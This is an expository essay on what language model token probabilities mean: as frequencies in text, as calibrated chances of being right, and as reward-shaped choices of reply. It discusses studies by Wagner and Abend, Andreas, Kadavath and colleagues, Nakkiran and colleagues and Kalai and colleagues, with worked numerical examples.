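Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and many people each write one word about a toss. The share who write "heads" depends on what they know and what they are trying to do:

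| The writers | Share of texts with "heads" |
|---|---|
| Saw the toss and always report it | 0.60 |
| Saw the toss, but report only half of the tails | 0.75 |
| Didn't see it, know the bias, and want to guess right | 1.00 |
| Didn't see it, know the bias, and guess "heads" 60% of the time | 0.60 |
| Didn't see it, think the coin is fair, and guess "heads" half the time | 0.50 |

If writers saw the outcome correctly and always report what they saw, the text frequency equals the event frequency. Wagner and Abend list several ways this can fail. A writer may deceive readers, misperceive the outcome, or leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Such omissions are one cause of the reporting bias that researchers have measured in real text.

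When the writers did not see the outcome, Wagner and Abend give two conditions that are jointly sufficient. The writer's estimate of the probability must be correct, and the writer must report it faithfully, which here means choosing each answer as often as that estimate says. The second condition is strange, because a sensible guesser would not meet it. Someone who always guesses "heads" is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses "heads" on 60% of tosses is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Wagner and Abend write the general case as a sum over the ways $f$ in which a writer might turn beliefs into words:

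$$p(\text{text reports } y \mid x) = \sum_f p(f \mid x)\; p(f \text{ gives } y)$$

Suppose every writer knows that a coin has a 0.60 chance of landing heads. If 30% of writers always guess the more likely side and 70% guess in proportion to the chances, the share writing "heads" is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. A model trained on their texts should then give "heads" a probability of 0.72, even though every writer knows the chance is 0.60.

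The two frequencies can also match by luck. If 60% of the writers are wrongly certain of heads and the other 40% are wrongly certain of tails, the share of "heads" is again 0.60. Even perfect reporters may describe the same event as "Heads" or "The coin landed on heads", so the frequency of either string depends on their style as well as on the coin.

The wording of a prompt can change which row of the table applies. Wagner and Abend compare the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with a question asking which word is most likely to follow it. After the unfinished sentence, the probability of "are" should be close to its frequency in text. After the question, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation, because people who answer such a question give their best answer. Wagner and Abend criticize earlier researchers for treating a gap between the two probabilities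 as a defect in the model.

Canberra is the capital of Australia, so that answer has an event probability of 1. If every writer knew the capital and reported it, every text that named one would say "Canberra". The 300 "Sydney" texts therefore come from writers who were mistaken or who were not trying to state the fact, and a model that matches their frequency has learned how often writers name Sydney for either reason.

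Wagner and Abend also imagine a model that, when asked about the shape of the Earth, answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%, based on a 2022 survey of American adults. In about one conversation in ten, this model would state with full confidence that the Earth is flat. The views in text might not match the survey, because some groups write much more than others, while a survey can correct for unequal representation. Even if they did match, Wagner and Abend argue, a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because 10% of people believe in it. They would rather have the model describe the disagreement and the evidence in a single answer.

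This argument is about what people should want from a chatbot, and it fits the text view well. If a tenth of the relevant texts call the Earth flat, then 0.10 is the probability that minimizes a base model's pretraining loss.

The share of writers who give an answer can also understate the evidence for it. Wagner and Abend mention a classic result about majority votes that applies when people's mistakes are independent. If each of 11 people has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 92% of the time. With 101 people, it is right more than 99.99% of the time. A reader who found that 70% of a large number of independent writers said "Canberra" should therefore be nearly certain of it, while a model that matched those writers would still give it a probability of 0.7. Wagner and Abend caution that this reasoning holds only in some domains. People who say "Sydney"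 probably share a reason, such as knowing that it is Australia's largest city, so their mistakes are not independent.

### Which text the frequency comes from

The text view specifies what is counted but not the reference class, the body of text in which it is counted, and its defenders describe that body differently. Aboulalaâ defines the target as the frequency of a sequence among all passages of the same length in all text produced in a language. Shanahan writes of the "vast public corpus of human-generated text". Developers train models on a sample that they have filtered, reweighted and supplemented with machine-written text, which matches neither description.

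The sample also contains many kinds of document. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes one way to model this, in which each document has a hidden context with its own next-word probabilities. If $s$ is the source of a document, $x$ is the text so far and $w$ is the next token, then

$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, p(w \mid s, x)$$

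The overall probability is an average of the sources' frequencies, each weighted by the probability that the text so far came from that source.

Suppose there are only two sources. Quiz pages complete the sentence about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 95% of the time, and casual posts do so 60% of the time. If the text so far is equally likely to have come from either, the probability of "Canberra" is

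$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.775$$

Now put the same words after a question number and the heading "Geography round". If quiz pages use that layout nine times as often as casual posts do, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915$$

The prompt has changed the estimate of who is writing but added no evidence about Australia. Developers can also change the probability of "Canberra" without changing the prompt. If they include each quiz page twice, the original weights of 0.5 and 0.5 become 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability rises from 0.775 to 0.833. All of these probabilities are correct frequencies for some collection of text.

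Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network infers the source of the text it predicts. He imagined an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe the claims in set A, a third believe the claims in set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, including claims that contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten claims each, without author labels, and trained a small neural network to predict them. When the network wrote its own articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A articles, the network wrote A claims 89% of the time.

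The mixture formula gives an ideal model's predictions for this encyclopedia. Suppose the two sets are the same size and do not overlap, so that authors who believe everything pick an A claim half the time. At the start of an article, the next claim comes from A with probability 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.5. One A claim rules out the B authors and makes an A author twice as likely as one who believes everything, so the probability rises to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83. After three A claims in a row it is 0.94. The probability keeps rising with each further A claim, and the calculation is the same whether or not those claims are true.

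Andreas concludes that when the people who wrote the training text have incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any claim, and that beliefs belong to the particular writers it is modeling. Some AI safety researchers make a similar point by calling base models simulators. They compare the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its output to things that happen under those laws. A base model can write both a flat-Earther's post and an astronomer's reply to it without holding either position.

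For this reason, prompts can greatly affect accuracy. Andreas describes a test by Stephanie Lin and colleagues with questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of a model's answers were truthful with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully about them, and below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the questions. On the text view, they changed how heavily the model weighted careful sources relative to careless ones.

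But the loss determines only the best output probabilities, not how a network computes them, so it does not establish Shanahan's claim that a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to the truth of the word sequences it predicts. Andreas's network learned to represent the type of author, which no training text stated, because doing so improved its predictions. If some authors are reliable, a network could for the same reason learn which claims are true, though its output probabilities after a casual post would still match the frequencies in casual posts.

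The forum essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* proposes that developers label training texts with their author, date and type, so that users can choose the reference class directly instead of hinting at it. The essay calls such a model a microscope into its dataset. It also warns that the presence of a label can itself be informative. For example, if most texts with a named author are academic papers, naming an author might make the model write like an academic.

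### Prompts that nobody has written before

Most prompts never occur in the training text, which is a serious problem for calling token probabilities frequencies. For example, probably nobody had ever written "My cousin's parrot asked me for the capital of Australia, so I told it". A count of its continuations would be zero out of zero, yet a model still gives "Canberra" a definite probability.

Builders of count-based models ran into this problem early. A longer context produces more natural text, but *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that it also makes sequences with no count more common. A single unseen sequence gives the whole sentence a probability of zero. Laplace smoothing, an old remedy, adds one to every count, but after a prompt with no counts at all, it gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. More data cannot solve the problem either. *On the Semantics of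 Large Language Models* points out that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows $10^{50}$ sequences of ten words. Most of those are gibberish, but the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 could contain only a minute fraction of the rest.

Neural networks handle new prompts by treating them like similar ones. Aboulalaâ explains that the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and that texts with similar continuations get similar lists, so what the network learns from one text carries over to others. A story about a neighbor's talking budgie might affect the probabilities after the parrot prompt. This works well in practice, but it means the network extrapolates its probabilities from similar texts instead of counting how often each continuation occurs.

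A defender can reply that the model's probability estimates a hypothetical frequency, the share of texts that would continue with "Canberra" if people kept writing as they do now and wrote the parrot sentence many times. Aboulalaâ's definition of the target does not quite provide this, because it refers to the text that people produce. If nobody ever writes the parrot sentence, there are no continuations to count. If exactly one person does, the frequency is 1 or 0, as it was for the Mets' record in games identical to the next one.

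Hájek gave fifteen arguments against the theory that probabilities are actual frequencies and another fifteen against the theory that they are hypothetical frequencies. In *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, Steeger reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism fails as an account of what probabilities are, although he defends a role for hypothetical frequencies.

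With language models, it is hard to decide which hypothetical texts to imagine. "Canberra" is a likely continuation if the parrot sentence comes from children's stories, but "to look it up" might be more likely if it comes from jokes. One could use the proportions of stories and jokes in the training text, but those are proportions among sentences that people did write, and they might not hold for this one.

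The training loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so it does not constrain a model's predictions in contexts that never occur. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models with practically equal test loss can therefore behave in markedly different ways. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) studies this with artificial languages, training models on strings that obey several rules at once and then testing them on prompts outside the training distribution. Suppose that every training string consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's. Given a prompt that starts with b, which no training string does, one model might add a's until the numbers match, while another might write only b's. Both could have the lowest possible loss. What they do after this prompt depends on the design of the network and the details of training, so the main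 argument for the text view does not apply to such prompts.

A defender of this view does better to drop the idea that each prompt has its own frequency, and to measure the model's calibration on documents held out of training. Nearly all of the preceding texts will be new to the model, and they may all differ, but the share of tokens given probability 0.7 that do come next is an actual frequency. If that share is close to 70%, the model's extrapolations match text on average over those positions. One can then repeat the check on narrower classes, such as jokes or sentences about animals, as Roth and Tolbert argued for predictors in general.

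This makes the text view testable for new prompts that resemble documents people write, but it helps much less with other prompts. *Taking LLMs Seriously* gives the example of asking a model for news articles from 2030. The training data contain no news from that year, so the model might extrapolate from older news or draw on science fiction. Nobody can compare its probabilities with the real articles until journalists write them.

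## The view that base models' probabilities track the chance of being right

When researchers test base models on quiz questions, they often find that answers with a probability of about 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, even though the pretraining loss depends only on which token comes next, whether or not the text is true. One explanation is that most text about settled facts is correct, so a model that predicts the text well also predicts the facts well. How far this explanation holds depends on why a model spreads its probability over several answers.

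### Two reasons for an uncertain prediction

A base model might give "Canberra" a probability of only 0.7 because writers disagree, as in the example of the 1,000 texts. It could also do so because it hasn't learned the answer, even though the texts all agree.

The first case is ignorance of the text. Suppose a local newspaper once printed the birthdays of ten people, all correctly, and no other text mentions them. A perfect model of this text would give each printed date a probability of 1. A real model is trained on the page only once, among trillions of tokens. Suppose it retains only enough to narrow each birthday to ten equally plausible dates, one of which is right. Its average loss is lowest, at 2.30, if it gives each of the ten dates a probability of 0.1. If it instead gave one date 0.5 for each person and split the rest evenly among the other nine, that date would be right for only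 one person in ten, and the average loss would rise to 2.67.

The model has now given a probability of 0.1 to each of 100 combinations of a person and a date, and 10 of them are right. Someone who samples one date for each person can expect one right answer in ten. The 0.1 is the frequency of right answers across the 100 combinations, not how often any one date follows that person's name in text, which is 1 for the printed date and 0 for the other nine. Because the newspaper made no mistakes, counting the combinations that match it gives the same frequency as counting the true ones.

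When writers disagree, a model's probabilities can match the text without matching the chance of being right. Suppose writers split 70 to 30 between two possible answers on each of 100 questions, and the majority is right on 90 of them. A model that has learned this text perfectly gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.7 every time. This is calibrated to the text, since 70% of the texts continue with that answer. But the majority's answer is true on 90% of the questions, so 0.7 is 20 percentage points too low as an estimate of truth. Someone who samples one answer per question from the model will be right on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of them on average.

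A larger model, or one trained on the newspaper page several times, could learn the ten birthdays and raise the probability of each from 0.1 to 1. No amount of training on the same texts would change the 0.7 on the disputed questions, because it already minimizes the loss. The view that probabilities track truth is therefore strongest where writers agree, the writers are right, and the model has learned only part of what they wrote. Many trivia questions probably meet these conditions. The probability alone does not show whether it comes from incomplete learning or from disagreement among writers.

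### Multiple choice and self-evaluation in 2022

Much of the early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, pretrained on 850 billion tokens, about a seventh as many as Olmo 3. Each prompt contained a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers then recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter.

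On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, the largest models' probabilities came close to how often the answers were correct. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt began with five solved examples. OpenAI reported a similar result for the pretrained version of GPT-4 in 2023. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration when models had to copy out the option in full instead of giving its letter. A letter is a single token, whereas a model that has to write out its answer divides its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

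The probability a model gives to a multiple-choice answer depends on the other options listed. If the options for the first US president are Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson, a model can give Washington a very high probability because the alternatives are absurd. To test whether the models could judge each option separately, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell markedly, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely even after five examples.

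They had more success asking about one answer at a time. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They tested each question twice, once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated on this test except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The same prompt can be used on answers that the model itself has produced. The probability it gives to "(A)" is then called P(True). This proved harder, and without solved examples P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically stayed near 50%. Twenty solved examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. In the paper's example, the question is whether James Monroe was the third US president, and the samples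 are Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. The samples show the model how widely its answers vary.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data with 20 labels of "I know" and 10 of "I don't know". A new output of the network, called P(IK), gave the predicted probability that the model could answer the question. Given one new trivia question it could usually answer and one it usually couldn't, the largest model gave the first a higher P(IK) 86% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.151, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The skill transferred unevenly to other tasks. On a test of filling in the last word of a passage, a model trained only on trivia had a Brier score of 0.431,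 worse than always saying 50%. After training on that task and others, it scored 0.108.

P(IK) rose when the prompt contained relevant evidence. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They had trained it only on questions alone. This suggests that the network contains usable information about how reliable its answers will be. It is weaker evidence about token probabilities, because P(IK) comes from a separate output with its own training. The share of right samples is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. In an example that the paper credits to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three-quarters of the time if it picks numbers at random.

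Kadavath and colleagues describe a correct answer as one that agrees with accepted truth "according to humans", and they list among the study's limitations that it does not separate the truth from what humans say. If the accepted answer to a question were wrong, a model would have scored well by repeating it.

### Grouping answers by meaning

People rarely put lettered questions to a chatbot. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Each string has its own probability. Nakkiran and colleagues, a group at Apple who presented their work at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, deal with this by introducing a function $B$ that sorts answers into classes. For a question $x$, it puts all three strings in the class "Canberra". The probability of a class $k$ is the sum over the strings $z$ in it:

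$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible string, so the researchers estimate the sum by sampling. They ask a model the same question 50 times at temperature 1 and group the answers into classes by meaning. If 35 of them mean Canberra, that class has a share of 0.7. The share of the most common class is the model's semantic confidence, and the model is right on a question if that class matches the answer key. The model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7.

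The function $B$ can sort answers by meaning, but it could also sort them by language or by whether their first word has eight letters. A model might be calibrated for one function and not for another. In the terms used here, choosing $B$ means choosing the counted property. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers any such function and is meant to explain when training on tokens should also produce calibration on the classes.

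### Calibration as a loss that no simple correction can lower

The theory generalizes the earlier example of a model that was right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, and could lower its loss by lowering its confidence. Take all the questions on which a model's semantic confidence is $c$, and let $a$ be the share on which the most common class is right. Now multiply the probability of every string in that class by $e^t$, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The average loss on these questions changes from $L(0)$ to

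$$L(t) = L(0) - a\,t + \log\bigl(c\,e^t + 1 - c\bigr)$$

The slope of this function at $t=0$ is $c - a$. If confidence exceeds the share of correct answers, a slightly negative $t$ reduces the loss, and if confidence is too low, a slightly positive $t$ does. Because the function is convex, no value of $t$ reduces the loss when this slope is zero. The slope is zero exactly when $c = a$, which is what calibration requires.

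In that example, the best multiplier $e^t$ is 0.643. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such correction, with a separate $t$ for each confidence level, would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for every sorting function and set of questions, a model is locally loss-optimal if and only if it is calibrated.

The model with the ten birthdays is locally loss-optimal despite its loss of 2.30, because it could lower that loss only by learning more about the ten people.

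### Why the model has to foresee its own answers

The correction applies to whole answers, but a language model can only adjust the probability of the next token. To lower the share of answers that mean "Canberra", it has to change the probability of the very first token, before the answer exists. Suppose a model starts its answer in one of three ways:

| First token | Probability | Chance that the answer will mean "Canberra" | Probability after the correction |
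|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| "It" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The semantic confidence is 0.40 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70, and the correction is meant to bring it down to 0.60. To do this, each token's probability has to be multiplied by

$$1 + (e^t - 1)\,g$$

and then rescaled, where $g$ is the number in the third column. The token "It" conveys nothing about geography. The right adjustment to it nevertheless depends on how often answers that begin with "It" go on to name Canberra. After "It", the model must also lower the chance of naming Canberra from 0.75 to 0.66. Only then do the two routes to "Canberra" add up to 0.60.

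Training can therefore find such a correction easily only if the network can predict, before it begins to answer, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes. It does not need to predict which class is right. This seems easy for a question about a capital city. It is much harder when a model reasons through many steps before answering, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail in that case. They also see no reason to expect calibration after training on a reward, which does not use cross-entropy loss.

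The equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality is the only step in the argument with a complete proof. A second step, the assumption that pretraining leaves no improvement the model could easily have learned, has some support from a 2024 theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues. Roughly, they showed that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks produces a network that those corrections can't improve. The theorem concerns the best network of a given size, which gradient descent may not find.

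The remaining link in the chain is the claim that a model that can foresee its answers can easily learn the correction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only that if a network already has access to numbers like those in the third column, a small additional circuit can turn its original token probabilities into the corrected ones. This shows that the correction is simple to represent, but training might still fail to find it. The researchers call the whole chain a conjectured mechanism.

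The theory also covers only the most common answer. Correcting the probability of every answer at once would take a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn from examples. So if a model gives 0.5 to one answer, 0.2 to another and splits the rest among others, the theory gives reason to expect the 0.5 to be calibrated, but not the 0.2.

### Tests on base models

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues used four sets of questions with open answers:

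| Question set | Content |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level math word problems |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | Mostly competition-level math |
| TriviaQA | Trivia |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions chosen because GPT models found them hard |

They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and began every prompt with five solved examples. The examples showed the model whether to reply in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence, or, for the math sets, after written reasoning. For the math sets, a program could usually extract and compare the final answers. In most other cases, another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, reduced each reply to a short answer and judged which answers meant the same thing. The tested models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. There were over 650 evaluations, including those of fine-tuned versions.

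Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered directly. Replying in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as expected if calibration depends on the meaning of the answer and not on its wording. Size also made little difference. Models with a billion parameters or fewer gave many more wrong answers than the large ones, but their confidence was correspondingly lower. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were better calibrated on questions with lettered options.

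Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of confidence. When the true share is 0.7, the share in 50 samples is typically off by about 0.06. The estimate is also biased upward when a model has no clear favorite. For one of the ten birthdays above, the most common date would turn up eight or nine times in 50 samples, so the measured confidence would be about 0.17 for a date with a one-in-ten chance of being right. This bias makes a calibrated model look overconfident. It could hide some underconfidence, but it would have made a uniformly overconfident group of models look even more overconfident.

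A further experiment tested whether the models that can predict their own answers are the calibrated ones. The researchers added a small set of trainable parameters to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the added parameters to produce, immediately after a GSM8K question, the final answer that the original model would have given. The target was the original model's distribution of answers, right or wrong, so training needed no answer key. They then measured how far the predicted distribution was from the actual one on 2,000 held-out questions.

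With three styles of reply, this gave 15 cases. The original model was well calibrated where the prediction was close. Prediction errors were large and calibration was poor when models wrote out their reasoning and when the smallest model replied in sentences. This agrees with the theory, and the check is useful because it can be run on questions with no known answers. But 15 cases from one family of models on one question set are few, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between direct answers and written reasoning. Long reasoning might make answers hard to predict and also harm calibration for some other reason.

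### Agreement with an answer key

In all these tests, "right" means that the answer matches a key, and the theory uses the same standard. In the formula for $L(t)$, $a$ is the share of questions on which the reference answer falls in the model's most common class, and the proof does not depend on where the reference answers came from. If the pretraining text contained plenty of material in the style of an astrology quiz, the same argument would predict calibration on questions such as which personality traits belong to people born under Leo, even though the answers in the key would not be true.

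The theory also needs a stronger assumption than the proof of equivalence suggests. Nakkiran and colleagues concede in a footnote that the model must be locally loss-optimal on each test set separately, not only on the pretraining text as a whole. Strictly, the theory applies only to a model tested on the same distribution it was trained on. Base models aren't pretrained only on GSM8K, for example, but the researchers suppose that they behave as if they were, because pretraining text is so large and varied.

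They also outline a more careful version, based on multicalibration. A model should be calibrated on each of several kinds of question if it can easily predict its own answers and recognize which kind of question it has received. Their four question sets are easy to tell apart, and five solved examples at the start of the prompt make it easier.

This condition helps explain how the same base model could match the truth in one setting and popular opinion in another. In the earlier example of 100 disputed questions, casual writers split 70 to 30 on each question, and the majority is right on 90 of them. Quiz pages might also print these questions, always with the correct answer. If the model can't tell which 10 the majority gets wrong, its loss is lowest when it gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.7 in a casual post and 0.9 on a quiz page, where that answer follows 90% of the time.

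The 0.9 is both the share of majority answers that are true and how often those answers appear on quiz pages. Good calibration on quizzes therefore does not refute the view that token probabilities estimate frequency in text. On that view, the solved examples have narrowed the reference class to documents that look like quizzes, most of which give correct answers. The experiments show that base models predict such documents well enough for their confidence to be useful, even for answers that they can word in many ways.

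The probabilities should then match the truth less well where this kind of text is unreliable. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, because it does not resemble the pretraining text closely enough. But Kadavath and colleagues found that their models were well calibrated on it when they could see lettered answer options, so the form of the question also matters.

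### Why calibrated base models still make errors

A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. The model with the ten birthdays was calibrated, and nine out of ten of its sampled dates were wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration leads to errors of this kind for certain facts. In this literature, hallucinating means producing a plausible but false statement.

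Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose the pretraining text contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only statement about that person. If the statements are put in random order, the last one has a 20% chance of being about a person who appears nowhere earlier. The next statement after the 100 million should have about the same chance of giving the birthday of someone new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

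About 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model produces should therefore be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. No rule connects people to their birthdays, so the model can only guess, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Nearly all of that 20% will be false. A model could memorize the birthdays of all 20 million people mentioned once and still be subject to the limit, because their number serves only to estimate how many birthdays are missing.

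Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With $s = 0.2$, $m = 364$ and $N = 10^8$, the error rate is at least $0.18 - \delta$. The earlier paper's simplest bound was too loose for this example because it subtracted 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays, that term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is larger than the 0.2 it is subtracted from.

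A model could avoid the errors by replying "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person. But if 20% of exchanges in the text give a date for an unfamiliar person, the model's probabilities would not match the text, and $\delta$ would be about 0.2. The error rate and the bound would both be zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would make no errors.

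The bound comes from turning a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The classifier must sort a mixture of statements, half drawn from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. When the facts are arbitrary and unseen, the classifier has no basis for telling true statements from errors, so the model must make errors.

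They expect a small $\delta$ for a reason close to the one Nakkiran and colleagues give. If the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold were multiplied by the same factor, the loss would begin to change at a rate exactly $\delta$ in size, so a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its loss by this rescaling alone. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, because it involves only one threshold and a model that gave every string the same probability would satisfy it.

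The limit does not apply to every kind of fact. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, and models seldom get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala note that references to published articles also tend to appear more than once, so calibration alone does not explain why models invent them. Calibration also does not require errors in arithmetic, which follows rules a model can learn.

The two papers also differ from the quiz studies in what they count, which is how often a particular statement appears among the statements people write. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability occur, on average, in that share of naturally occurring text. Suppose one in every 10,000 statements of someone's birthday gives Einstein's. A calibrated model writing such statements without a prompt states his with a probability of 0.0001, even though the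 date is certainly right.

This theory connects probabilities to truth by assuming that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper that builds on the same framework, points out that it has no separate notion of truth, because it defines a fact as a statement that the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Real pretraining text contains many mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect base models trained on it to make more errors than their bound requires.

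## The view that fine-tuned probabilities are choices of reply

Pretraining fits a model's probabilities to text. Training on a reward has no such target and makes high-scoring replies more likely. On a third view, the token probabilities of a reward-trained model are therefore choices about how often to give each reply, not estimates of how often people write it or how likely it is to be true.

If a fine-tuned model that answers in one word gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.92, about 920 of 1,000 replies sampled at temperature 1 will be "Canberra". The 0.92 is therefore correct by construction as a frequency among the model's own replies to this prompt. The same is true of a base model, but pretraining also fits a base model's probabilities to frequencies in text, so they can be too high or too low compared with those frequencies. A choice of reply can earn more or less reward, but it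 has nothing outside the model to match.

### Why a rewarded guess goes to the likelier side

Wagner and Abend illustrate this view with their biased coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. Suppose a model must name the result of a toss it hasn't seen, and training gives it 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If it writes "heads" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

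This is highest at $p = 1$, so a model that knew the coin's bias exactly should still call heads every time, like the sensible human guessers in the earlier example.

Wagner and Abend separate three tasks involving a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The first is to continue a text about a toss, where the ideal probability of "heads" is the word's frequency in such texts. (Language models commonly favor "heads" here, even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.) The second is to predict the toss, where the ideal probability of "heads" is 1. The third is to report the coin's chances, where the ideal model writes "60%" with a probability of 1. A single model could do all three perfectly, so a probability of 1 for "heads" when predicting the toss does not show that the model is wrong about the coin's chances.

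### The effect of a reward with a penalty

Developers usually stop short of this extreme by adding a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier distribution. The size of the effect is then easy to derive. Let $p_{\text{base}}(y)$ be the base model's probability for reply $y$, let $r(y)$ be the expected reward for that reply, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes

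$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the distance from the base model. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so we introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each $p(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

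Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\bigl(r(y)/\beta\bigr)$$

Since $J$ is concave, this is the maximum. Each reply's base probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The loss-reducing corrections in the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues have the same form, but the size of their factor depends on what lowers the loss instead of what earns reward.

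Now take 100 questions with two possible answers each. The base model gives the first answer 0.6 and the second 0.4. The first is right on 60 of the questions and the second on the other 40, so the model is calibrated. If it can't tell the 60 questions from the 40, the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the first answer become

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{0.6-0.4}{0.1}\right) = 1.5 \times e^2 \approx 11.1$$

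which is a probability of about 0.92. The first answer is still right on 60% of the questions, so a calibrated model has become overconfident by 32 percentage points without learning or forgetting any facts. The table shows the same calculation for other penalties:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of the first answer | Share of questions where it is right | Share of sampled answers that are right |
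|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reward training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last column shows why developers accept the change. As the probability of the model's most probable answer rises, users who sample one answer get more right answers, up to the 60% they would get if the model always gave its most probable answer. But the difference between 0.80 and 0.92 comes from a training setting and doesn't correspond to anything about the questions or what people have written on them.

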